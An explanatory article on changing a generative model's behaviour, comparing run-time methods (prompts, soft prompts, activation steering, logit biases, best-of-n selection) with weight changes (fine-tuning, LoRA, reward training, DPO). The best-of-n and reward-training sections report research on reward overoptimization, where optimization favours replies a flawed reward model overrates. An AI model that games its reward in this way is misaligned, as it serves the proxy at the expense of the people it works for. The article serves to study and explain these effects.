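# Controlling a generative model at run time or by changing its weights

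## At which points can a generative model's behaviour be changed?

A generative model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large number of examples and then produces text (language models), images (image generators) or other material. What it learns is stored in its *weights*, also called parameters, which are numbers, often billions of them. Training determines their values, which then stay fixed while the model answers requests.

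A developer can change a generative model's behaviour in two broad ways. *Run-time conditioning* leaves the weights alone and alters something else while the model runs, such as the instructions it receives. It is also called inference-time conditioning, because engineers call the use of a trained model "inference". *Parameter-level modification* changes the weights, usually through further training. The choice affects cost, side effects, how easily anyone can undo the change and whether an outsider can detect it. Each option covers several quite different methods, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the model works.

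### From a request to a reply

In the strict sense, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, given the tokens so far, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Most English tokens correspond to a word. German text is split into smaller pieces, and in the textbook's example, the 12-word title of a paper by Einstein becomes 27 tokens.

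When a request arrives, the program splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer uses its weights to combine a token's vector with information from the tokens before it, and outputs a new vector. The vectors inside the network are called *activations*. The network uses the same weights for every request but computes new activations for each text.

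From the last activation the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. This score is the *logit*, and a formula known as the softmax converts logits into probabilities:

P(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

Here z_w is the logit of token w, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

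Jurafsky and Martin give an example that starts with "so long and thanks for". The next word is "all" with a probability of 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. If the model draws "all", it adds the word to the text, and "the" then has a probability of 0.77. The outcome is sensitive to the logits. If those first four words were the whole vocabulary, lowering the logit of "all" by 1 would reduce its probability from 0.44 to about 0.22 and make "the" the most likely word, at about 0.46. Changing one early word can also change the rest of the reply, since the model continues from whatever it has already produced.

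Taken over a whole reply y, the model's output distribution is

P_θ(y | c, x) = ∏_t P_θ(y_t | c, x, y_<t)

where θ stands for the weights, x for what the user typed and c for the context that the developer supplies. The token at position t is y_t, and y_<t is everything the model generated before it. The main part of c is usually the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages. It can also hold worked examples, or documents that a search step has fetched. The network reads c and x as one run of tokens, with markers to show which part came from whom. For an image generator y is a picture and the steps in between differ, but θ, c and x keep their roles.

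### Where the weights come from

Each stage of training can change a model's behaviour by changing its weights. Jurafsky and Martin divide training into four stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in enormous collections of text, mostly from the web. Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues the training on instructions paired with good responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, and pushes the model towards the chosen one. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards the model for correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics. The stages after pretraining are called post-training, and *fine-tuning* means any further training of an already trained model. Developers vary the order of the post-training stages. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that the open model OLMo 2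 went through SFT, then preference optimization, then reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before preference optimization and finished with a further alignment stage.

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published the data, the code and the saved copies of the weights ("checkpoints") for every stage. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, according to Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) in *Olmo 3*. "Midtraining" followed, with 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then a stage for long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training at 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the total for the 7-billion-parameter version. Post-training took a larger share of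 the time, about 9 of 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, partly because the team ran each post-training stage several times with different settings.

Ettinger and colleagues made several models from one base model. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, Olmo 3 Instruct gives short, direct replies, and Olmo 3 RL-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. So a small fraction of the training data can substantially affect how a model behaves. But the effects of the training stages overlap. The team deliberately put instructions and reasoning traces into the midtraining data to prepare for later stages, so a behaviour that appears after fine-tuning may have started earlier.

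A developer releases a model after training it. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the weights so that anyone can run them, while the developer of a closed-weight model only lets people use it through an app or a programming interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that nobody can recall open weights once they are published. It also distinguishes models from systems. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing.

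A *deployed system* is therefore the weights together with every prompt, filter and sampling rule through which users reach them. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026), a conceptual paper from a consultancy, expresses the distribution users face as a function of eight things: base weights, supervised fine-tuning, preference training, hidden system instructions, retrieved documents, activation-level interventions, logit rules and the sampler's settings. The first three are incorporated into the weights, θ, during training, before a user types anything. The other five act while the model runs, and a filter on finished replies can come after all of them.

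### One rule and five places to enforce it

Suppose a coffee-machine manufacturer runs a customer-service assistant on another company's model, an arrangement the *International AI Safety Report* uses to illustrate deployment. The assistant must not recommend competitors' products. A customer writes that her grinder has broken and asks what to buy. The manufacturer could intervene at any of the following points.

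| Where | What changes | What the company would do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | θ becomes θ′ | Fine-tune the model on sample conversations in which the assistant keeps to the company's own range, edit selected weights directly, or, much earlier, leave reviews of rival grinders out of the training data |
| Developer's context | c becomes c′ | Write "Do not recommend other manufacturers' products" into the system prompt, add a few model answers, or supply only the company's own catalogue |
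| Activations | h becomes h + λv | Find a direction v that separates replies recommending rivals from replies that do not, and push the activations the other way with a negative λ |
| Logits | z becomes z + λs | Use a scoring rule s that lowers the logits of tokens that begin rivals' names |
| Finished replies | which y reaches the customer | Generate several replies, check each for a recommendation of a rival, and send one that passes |

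The rule is more complicated than it looks. If the customer asks whether a rival's filter fits her machine, the assistant should answer, even though that means naming the rival. An assistant can also recommend a product without saying "I recommend". Camargo, writing about assistants that covertly favour a sponsor, lists subtler ways: naming one brand first, pairing it with words like "reliable", or mentioning only one side's faults. A penalty on a brand name catches some of these but also suppresses harmless mentions. A check on the finished reply can use the whole text, but its accuracy depends on the checker.

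Limited access to a model narrows the choice further. A company that rents a model can always write its own system prompt and inspect the replies. It can adjust logits or order a fine-tuning run only if the model's owner allows it, and steering activations requires access to the inside of the network. Almost no one except the model's maker can change the pretraining data. Ettinger and colleagues put the computing cost of their 56 days at about $2.75 million, for a model far smaller than the leading commercial models.

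The five points also lie along one path, so a change at one affects those after it. New words in c produce different activations, which produce different logits. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) treat prompting as a kind of activation steering. They found that a prompt intervenes strongly on some tokens and barely on others, a pattern that popular steering methods do not reproduce.

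*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a prompt changes the context that later layers read, whereas a vector added at the current token cannot alter anything the network computed for earlier tokens. This makes a well-known analogy a little too neat. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning to reshaping a landscape, prompting to choosing another starting point and steering to deflecting the path across it, but a prompt does more than set the starting point. *RealControlBench* also explains how the three methods can be compared. A sentence, a vector and a weight change have no common unit, but each induces an output distribution, and those distributions can be compared.

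### Yardsticks

The coffee company needs to know whether the assistant has stopped recommending rivals and whether it still does its job. Cai and colleagues combine these requirements in one definition. Let G be the expected value of the behaviour being controlled, such as the share of replies that recommend a rival, and U the expected value of what should stay intact, such as the share of repair questions answered correctly. An intervention succeeds on a given request if G falls inside a target range and U does not drop below a floor. The company might ask for G under one in a thousand and U above 95 per cent. An assistant that refuses to discuss grinders would easily meet the requirement for G but not the one for U.

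*Reliability* is how consistently an intervention produces the wanted behaviour across inputs and over long use. The definition by Cai and colleagues applies to one context at a time, so an intervention may meet it for the broken grinder but not when a customer asks for a comparison of five brands, or asks the same question again forty messages later. Ostermann and colleagues also want behaviour to stay stable under repeated trials, varied input and changing conditions.

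*Spillover* is a change in behaviour that the intervention was not meant to affect. Ostermann and colleagues measure its absence, which they call specificity. In the example, spillover might be a refusal to say whether a rival's filter fits, or worse arithmetic after fine-tuning. The refusal is easy to anticipate, but the decline in arithmetic will be noticed only if somebody tests for it.

*Reversibility* is the extent to which someone can undo a change without lasting side effects. Deleting a sentence from the system prompt immediately undoes its effect. Ostermann and colleagues call fine-tuning hard to reverse, which is true for anyone who has only the altered weights, but a company that kept the original weights can load them again.

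*Durability* is how well the behaviour holds up when users try to talk the assistant out of it, when the model is trained further, or when a new party takes control of it. Durability tends to conflict with reversibility, because if the company can delete a rule in a minute, so can a successor. Durability is harder to achieve with open weights, because their safeguards are easier to remove and whoever downloads them can run them outside any monitored environment.

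*Auditability* is how well someone can establish what changed, who changed it and with what effect. It depends on what that person can see. The company's staff can read and date every version of the system prompt, while a customer sees only replies. For weights, *Represented but misread* uses the published checkpoints of OLMo and Apertus to follow the effects of post-training one stage at a time. Most outsiders have no comparable access to the most advanced models, since public knowledge of how companies develop and safeguard them is limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

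### Methods on the boundary

Some methods do not fit clearly into either category. The best known is the soft prompt, a short series of vectors that the developer places before the user's input in place of written instructions. The developer trains these vectors until the model behaves as wanted, leaving the model's weights unchanged. *Manipulating Transformer-Based Models* (2025) discusses soft prompts under prompt-level steering and notes that the method trains only a few thousand parameters. Ostermann and colleagues classify it as parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Both classifications are defensible, because the method requires a training run, like fine-tuning, and the trained vectors then act as part of c, like a system prompt.

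The confusion comes from failing to separate whether a method involves training from whether it changes the model's weights. Ordinary fine-tuning does both, and a system prompt does neither. A soft prompt is trained but leaves the weights unchanged. Other methods change the weights without training. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) covers both activation editing and targeted weight edits, so a "training-free" method may still change the weights. *Steer2Edit* (2026) proposes using findings from activation steering to edit individual components of the model.

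A workable test is to compare the weights that produce the reply before and after the intervention. If they are identical, the method is run-time conditioning, even if it required training. A soft prompt is therefore conditioning, while a direct weight edit is modification. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that learns a small addition to each weight matrix, also counts as modification, although a developer who stores the addition in a separate file can remove it to recover the original model exactly.

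The test determines which label applies, but little else. The coffee company could remove a soft prompt as quickly as a written one, but a reviewer who opened the soft prompt to check what the assistant had been told about rival grinders would see a list of numbers.

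## How do interventions at run time work?

The table compares the access and preparation that five run-time methods need, and what each adds to the cost of a request.

| Method | Access at run time | Work beforehand | Extra cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples | Text | Writing and testing the prompt | Processing the added tokens |
| Soft prompt | Input vectors, sometimes vectors in every layer | A training run through the frozen model | Processing the added vectors |
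| Activation steering | Activations | Contrasting examples, then a search for a layer and a strength | One vector addition per steered token and layer |
| Logit intervention | Logits | A table of token scores, or auxiliary models | Almost none with a table; extra models running at every token otherwise |
| Best-of-n selection | Text | A checker or scoring model | n replies and n checks instead of one reply |

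### Instructions and examples

An instruction can affect the reply only through *attention*, the operation by which a layer brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. Each layer contains many attention "heads" that do this in parallel. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, set out the calculation for a single head. From the current token's vector h, the head computes a query q = W_Q h. From the vector h_j of each token it can draw on, it computes a key k_j = W_K h_j and a value v_j = W_V h_j. The three matrices W are part of the model's weights. The head's output is

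o = Σ_j a_j v_j / Σ_j a_j, where a_j = exp(q · k_j / √d_k)

and d_k is the length of the key vectors. The output is therefore a weighted average of the values, in which a token counts for more if its key matches the query.

Adding a token to the prompt adds one term to each sum. How much difference this makes depends on the query, which changes from token to token. Take the coffee-machine company's instruction not to recommend other manufacturers' products, and suppose that the weights a_j of all the other tokens add up to 10 in some head. While the assistant writes that it is sorry to hear about the broken grinder, the instruction might have a weight of 0.1 and supply about 1 per cent of the head's output. Just before the assistant names a product, the query may match the instruction's keys much better. If the weight rises to 10, the instruction supplies half of the output. (The numbers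 are invented, but the mechanism is the real one.)

Worked examples in the prompt act in the same way. The developer places a few customer questions with sample answers before the real question, and the network uses them as it generates its reply. Engineers call this in-context learning. Ostermann and colleagues note that the results depend on the phrasing of the prompt and the order of the examples. The results also depend on how much text the model can process at once. GPT-3, released in 2020, could process only 2,048 tokens, which ruled out long lists of examples. Current models accept far more, but each new token of the reply still attends to everything in the prompt, so a long system prompt adds some computation to every request.

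### Soft prompts

A written prompt can use only the vectors that belong to real tokens. The best possible instruction may not consist of these, and searching through combinations of words is slow. Soft prompts avoid this search because their vectors can be adjusted directly as numbers.

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, trained such vectors much as developers train weights. Their program runs an example through the frozen model, compares the output with the desired answer, and calculates how a small change to each number in the soft prompt would affect the error. It then adjusts the soft prompt to reduce the error and moves on to the next example.

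A related method, prefix-tuning, adds learned vectors at every layer instead of only at the input. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) reasoned that this gives more control because the network no longer has to compute the higher layers' activations from the input vectors. They taught GPT-2 to turn tables of data into sentences by training about 0.1 per cent as many parameters as full fine-tuning does. Training the prefix directly was unstable, so they generated it from a smaller matrix with an auxiliary network, which they could discard afterwards. A pass through 22,000 examples took 0.2 hours, against 0.3 hours for fine-tuning. The method therefore saves much more storage than training time. It also lets one copy of the model serve many customers, because requests in the same batch can use different prefixes.

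Soft prompts can be very small. According to *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to fine-tuning methods that train few parameters, the language model T5-large performed no better with soft prompts longer than 20 vectors, or about 20,000 numbers. But soft prompts at the input matched full fine-tuning only in models of around 10 billion parameters, so a developer with a small model may need one of the other methods.

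### Activation steering

Steering usually requires no training, because the vector comes from simple averages. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, describe the standard recipe, known as difference of means:

1. Collect pairs of replies to the same prompt, one of which shows the behaviour while the other does not. In the coffee company's case, one reply would recommend a rival's grinder and the other the company's own.
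2. Run both replies through the model and record the activations a⁺ and a⁻ at a chosen layer.
3. Average the differences over all N pairs to obtain the steering vector, v = (1/N) Σ_i (a_i⁺ − a_i⁻).
4. When the model answers a new request, replace the activation h at that layer with h′ = h + αv.

A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative α weakens it. If activations consisted of only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for replies that recommend rivals and (1, 1) for the others, v would be (2, 0), and steering with α = −1 would turn an activation of (2.5, 4) into (0.5, 4). The second number, which has nothing to do with rivals, would stay the same. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and v will usually include something besides the intended behaviour.

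An early method, Activation Addition, took the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts, so the vector also contained whatever else distinguished those two texts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) reduced this problem by averaging over hundreds of varied pairs. It added the vector at every token after the prompt.

The recipe doesn't specify which layer to use, and the best one differs between behaviours and models. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) points out that a test at one fixed layer can make steering look unreliable even when it would work well at another layer. Trying every layer avoids this problem, but testing all combinations of the 22 layers and five strengths that Hundia and colleagues considered takes 110 runs for one behaviour in one model.

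They also found a cheaper way. For each layer, they project the recorded activations onto the line along v, which gives every activation a single coordinate. They then compute

d′ = |mean(P⁺) − mean(P⁻)| / √(½ (var(P⁺) + var(P⁻)))

where P⁺ and P⁻ are the coordinates of the two groups. A high d′ means that replies with and without the behaviour form two compact, well-separated clusters. The calculation reuses activations from step 2, so it requires no further runs of the model.

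On multiple-choice questions, testing only the three layers with the highest d′ recovered a median of 97 per cent of the improvement available at the best layer, with 15 runs instead of 110. The single top layer recovered 83 per cent. These medians cover five behaviours in three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and some cases were considerably worse. For hallucination in Gemma-2-9B, steering raised accuracy from 0.32 to 0.76 with the shortcut and to 0.96 with the full search. ("Accuracy" here is the share of questions on which the steered model picked the intended answer.)

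A long free-text reply has no single token at which to record the activation, so researchers must also choose how to record it. Hundia and colleagues tried the average over the reply, its last token and the position just before it begins. The three-layer shortcut still recovered a median of 90 to 100 per cent of the available improvement. A related attempt to predict from the activations whether steering would succeed on an individual request worked for some multiple-choice datasets but gave inconsistent results in free text.

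*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* uses a different measure for the same purpose. For each concept, it calculates the average similarity in direction among 500 difference vectors, which come from 5 pairs of prompts and 100 questions. If the vectors at some layer point in many directions, their mean represents none of them well. Layers where the directions were more similar were more likely to be good places to steer, given a suitable strength.

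The strength α also needs testing, since a small value may do nothing and a large one damages the text. Its effect also depends on how many tokens are steered. Most methods add the vector at every generated token, but Zhu and Zhu found that steering only one to five tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt, often retains much of the control. In one example, they steered a single token towards refusal, and the model generated "Sorry" next and completed the refusal without further steering.

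A short intervention may need to be stronger. Zhu and Zhu derive a rule for replacing steering of strength λ at a set of positions S with steering of strength β at one position j:

β = λ · Σ_{i∈S} a_i / a_j

If an attention head gives equal weight to 128 positions, a strength of 0.1 at each corresponds to 12.8 at one of them. This rule approximately matches the output of one attention head, but behaviour over a whole reply may still differ. The effect may persist because later tokens attend to the altered activation or because they attend to the word "Sorry", and the experiments do not separate these explanations.

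### Imitating a prompt with a steering vector

Plain steering adds the same vector αv wherever it acts, whereas a prompt affects some tokens more than others, as the attention formula would suggest. To measure this, Heyman and Vandeputte had a model write a reply under a prompt that called for some trait, then ran the same reply through the model with and without that prompt. The difference between the two sets of activations shows how much the prompt changed them at each token.

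A prompt that made Llama-3.2-3B sycophantic had its effect mostly at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could turn either towards flattery or away from it. One would expect this if the model attends to the instruction mainly where it is relevant. A constant vector pushes just as hard on tokens that have no bearing on whether the reply is flattering.

Heyman and Vandeputte therefore built a method that varies the strength by token, which they call Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR). It replaces h with

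h′ = h + α · ReLU(w · h + b) · z

Here z is the steering direction, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The vector w and the number b determine how strongly to steer, given the current activation. If w · h + b is negative, that token receives no steering.

The training data for a PSR model are replies generated with the steering prompt, excluding any that were incoherent or lacked the trait. These replies are run through the model without the prompt, and w, b and z are adjusted until the steered activations are as close as possible to the prompted ones. One version intervenes at a single layer, and another has separate values of w, b and z for every layer. After training, the method adds only a small calculation per token at run time and doesn't require the steering prompt.

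The main test covered three traits (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating), with ten replies to each of 20 questions per trait. A language model scored how strongly each reply showed the trait. Stronger steering generally makes text less coherent, so the fairest comparison sets each method to the average coherence of prompting:

| Trait score at the coherence of prompting | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
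|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant vector trained to imitate the prompt, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors trained to imitate the prompt, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

At a single layer, varying the steering strength clearly helps. But much of the improvement over difference of means comes from training the vector to imitate the prompt. When the intervention covers all layers, constant vectors do about as well as PSR, probably because the network partly corrects for uniform steering. Heyman and Vandeputte found that a constant vector at one layer left the activations further from the prompted ones than they would have been without steering, but the gap shrank in later layers. Prompting does produce an uneven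 pattern, but a steering method may not need to copy it explicitly.

PSR did less well on formatting instructions. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7 per cent of them when they were in the prompt, but 71.9 per cent with the best PSR variant. Some instructions did not fit a single direction z, however long the training. Others contain a variable, such as the number of sections requested, which one fixed vector cannot represent. PSR was also tested on the AxBench benchmark, with 500 varied concepts for each of two models and scores out of 2. The all-layer version scored 0.871 on the smaller model, compared with 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 on the larger, compared with 1.075. However, the smaller model's replies became noticeably less relevant to the question.

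A theoretical result suggests that imitation should work for simple prompts and become harder for complicated ones. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under a fairly weak condition, changing the vector of one existing token can reproduce exactly what an added prompt token does to the output of an attention head, so that the altered token plays the role of both. But the proof holds the rest of the context fixed and starts from one particular query. The same change also works for a family of other queries. Outside that family, the error grows with distance from it, and each additional prompt token can make the family smaller. Consistent with this, longer prompts tended to produce larger errors in measurements on OLMo 3 7B.

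### Changing the logits

A logit intervention changes only the final scores, z′ = z + λs. Suppose the model is choosing between two answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Adding 2 to the second answer's logit multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4, from 1:9 to 7.4:9. This raises its probability from 0.1 to about 0.45.

The effect of the same addition depends on the token's starting probability. A token at 0.5 rises to 0.88, while one at 0.001 rises only to 0.007. A fixed bias can therefore settle the choice between tokens with similar probabilities, but it rarely produces a word that the model gave almost no probability. A developer can force such a word by raising λ, at the risk of producing nonsense.

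The difficult part is choosing s. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, derive it by counting how often each token occurs in texts that fit the target, such as simple language, and in other texts. They take the difference of the log-odds and divide it by the standard error, so that a token seen only twice does not receive an extreme score. These scores form a fixed table. At each step of generation, their program takes the most probable candidates, finds those with the highest scores in the table, and adds a constant to their logits. Restricting the change to likely candidates keeps the text fluent.

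In the reading-level test with Llama 3.1 8B, a constant of 1.5 worked best, and larger values reduced accuracy. The text reached the intended level 84.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37.1 per cent for prompting. But the model was not instruction-tuned, so the result is weak evidence of how the method compares with prompting an ordinary chat model.

A table gives a token the same score in every context. Its scores also apply to tokens rather than whole words, so a penalty on the first token of a rival's name may suppress unrelated words that begin with the same token. An older method called DExperts computes new scores at each step. It runs two other language models, an "expert" trained on wanted text and an "anti-expert" trained on unwanted text, and uses the difference between their logits as s. This takes context into account, but two more models have to run for every token.

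### Choosing among several replies

The last method, *best-of-n* selection, leaves generation as it is. The program samples n replies to the same request, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this as a random search for a high-scoring output. The method requires no further training and works with almost any model.

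If the wanted answer has a probability of 0.1, the chance that six samples include it at least once is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 0.47. That is close to the 0.45 from the logit example, but it requires generating six replies instead of one. Raising the chance to 95 per cent would take 29 samples, or about 3,000 if the answer had a probability of 0.001. Selection is therefore a poor way to obtain behaviour that the model hardly ever produces.

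These figures assume that the checker recognizes the wanted answer. For a vaguer goal, such as a helpful reply, developers use a *reward model*, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of replies to predict which one they would prefer. Its scores contain errors, and choosing the highest-scoring reply favours replies that it overrates. The top-scoring of six replies to the customer with the broken grinder is probably good, but the top-scoring of 60,000 may well recommend a rival in wording that was absent from the reward model's training data.

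Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Since human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They treated its "gold" scores as the truth and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then used each smaller model to select the highest-scoring of n replies, and checked the gold scores of the selected replies. As n grew, the gold score first rose and later fell, while the smaller models' own scores kept rising.

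To describe the curve, they used the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For best-of-n, the divergence from the original model is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 0.96 for six samples and 10 for 60,000. The gain in gold score followed

R = A√KL − B·KL

with constants A and B that depend on the reward model. The first term dominates at small n and the second at large n. The gain peaks where √KL = A/(2B), and by the time KL is four times as large as at the peak, nothing remains of it. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

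Normally distributed random error does not explain the decline. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. True quality would then keep rising as selection gets harder, though only half as much as the score. Because true quality fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or another mechanism is involved, such as a relation between score and quality that no longer holds for unusual replies.

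The amount of preference data limits how hard one can usefully select. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. The maximum achievable gain grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, more samples don't help and may do harm. Taken at face value, the formula implies that going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the maximum gain by only about a quarter.

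A developer can also select outputs less greedily. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a "soft" version of best-of-n, which can be set anywhere between ordinary sampling and always taking the highest score. Developers can also combine several reward models, but *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that this reduces the problem without eliminating it. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proposes a selection rule that is pessimistic about uncertain scores. In its experiments, increasing n eventually made best-of-n less accurate but did not reduce the pessimistic rule's accuracy.

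## How do changes to the weights work?

Best-of-n selection requires extra computation for every request. A developer can instead train the model once on good replies, adjusting the weights until it tends to produce such replies on its own. Most methods adjust the weights in many small steps, but a few calculate the change with a formula instead of training.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The training data are requests paired with the replies the developer wants. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the goal as maximizing the log-probability of every token in those replies. Put the other way round, training minimizes the loss

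L(θ) = −Σ_(x,y) Σ_t log P_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

A token that the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one at 0.01 adds about 4.6. As with soft prompts, the program calculates how each trained number affects the loss (the gradient ∇L) and adjusts it to reduce the loss, but here the numbers are the weights:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

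The last matrix in the network shows what one step does. This matrix has a row u_w for each token w, and the token's logit is u_w · h, where h is the last activation. For this matrix the step comes to

u_w ← u_w + η(1 − P(w))h for the wanted token
u_w ← u_w − ηP(w)h for every other token

Suppose the coffee company's assistant is about to name a grinder. It gives the rival's brand a probability of 0.6, the company's own brand 0.3 and some third word 0.1. Let h be (2, 1) and η be 0.1. The row for the company's brand gains (0.14, 0.07), and the row for the rival's loses (0.12, 0.06). The own brand rises to 0.44 and the rival falls to 0.46. (Real learning rates are far smaller, and training takes many more steps.)

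The model uses the same rows in every other conversation, so the step can also affect its answers there. Where the activation is h′, the step changes the logit of the company's brand by η(1 − P(w))(h · h′), or 0.07 times h · h′. If a customer asks who made the filter in her hand and the activation there is (2, −1), the logit rises by 0.21, although nobody wanted a change. The step has no effect only where h′ is perpendicular to h. When activations have thousands of numbers, many directions are perpendicular to h, but related requests tend to have similar activations. The developer can add conversations in which the assistant correctly names a rival, so that training also lowers the brand's logit there, but this helps only with the situations somebody thought of.

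Earlier matrices have the same problem. For a matrix with input vector a, the step from a single token is −ηδaᵀ, where δ contains the derivatives of the loss with respect to the matrix's outputs. This step is a column times a row, which is called a *rank one* matrix. The rank of any matrix is the smallest number of such products that add up to it. Fine-tuning adds up the steps from many tokens, so the total change can have a high rank.

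Training also needs much more memory than running the model. The program has to store a gradient and running averages for each weight, often at higher precision than the weight itself. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a series of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many processors as generating text with the same model.

### LoRA

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, limits the rank of the change in advance. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

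W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank r = 8, B has 4096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4096 columns. Together, B and A contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many as W. The constant α scales the product BA that is added to W. B starts at zero, so the model behaves as before until the first training step.

Hu and colleagues applied the method to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, at rank 4 and only in the matrices that compute attention queries and values. Memory use during training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and training ran about 25 per cent faster. The resulting file was 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the whole model. A company with 100 customized versions would need about 354 gigabytes of storage instead of 35 terabytes.

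The developer can add BA into W before deployment, which leaves the model as fast as the original, and subtract it again later. The developer can also keep BA in a separate file. Thinking Machines notes that current serving software can hold many of these files in memory and answer requests from different customers in one batch.

Thinking Machines tested whether the low rank makes the result worse by comparing LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. On small and medium-sized sets of instructions or reasoning examples, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning. With more data than the added matrices could absorb, learning slowed down, and the slowdown began earlier at lower ranks.

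LoRA's results also depend on which matrices it adapts. Besides attention, each layer contains a block called the MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. Hu and colleagues left the MLPs frozen, but Thinking Machines got clearly better results by adapting them. Adapting only the MLPs, with 240 million trained numbers, worked better than adapting only attention, with 250 million. LoRA also needed a learning rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning did, so an experiment that uses the same rate for both can make LoRA look weaker than it is.

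### Training on rewards and preferences

Supervised fine-tuning requires somebody to supply the right reply. Reward training requires only a way to score the replies that the model produces. Its usual objective is to maximize

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(P_θ ‖ P_ref)

where y is a reply drawn from the model in training, r is its reward and P_ref is the model before this stage. The KL term penalizes the new model for moving away from the old one, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without it, training can drive the model towards whatever replies the reward overrates, the same problem that affects best-of-n. The distribution that maximizes J has a known formula, which turns out to link this kind of training with run-time methods.

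In practice the program works with a group of replies at a time. Suppose it samples four replies to the customer with the broken grinder. One recommends the company's own grinder and gets a reward of 1, while three recommend a rival and get 0. The mean is 0.25, so the good reply has an "advantage" of +0.75 and each of the others −0.25. Leaving the KL term aside, the program then takes the step

θ ← θ + η Σ_i A_i ∇ log P_θ(y_i | x)

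with A_i for the advantage of reply i. This amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own replies, except that bad replies count negatively. If all four replies earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the request contributes nothing. A good reply with a probability of 0.001 would be missing from about 99.6 per cent of such groups. Reward training is therefore slow to start on behaviour that the model almost never shows, which is one reason to do some supervised fine-tuning first.

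Ostermann and colleagues list Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) among the methods that need no reward model, but GRPO still needs a score for every reply. That score can come from an automatic check or from a reward model. Older methods used a different model to estimate how much reward to expect, and GRPO replaces that model with the average reward of a group of replies.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) really does without scores. It uses pairs of a chosen reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, and minimizes

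−log σ( β log[P_θ(y⁺|x) / P_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[P_θ(y⁻|x) / P_ref(y⁻|x)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen reply gains probability relative to the rejected one, compared with the original model. The program can work through a fixed file of pairs and doesn't have to generate replies during training.

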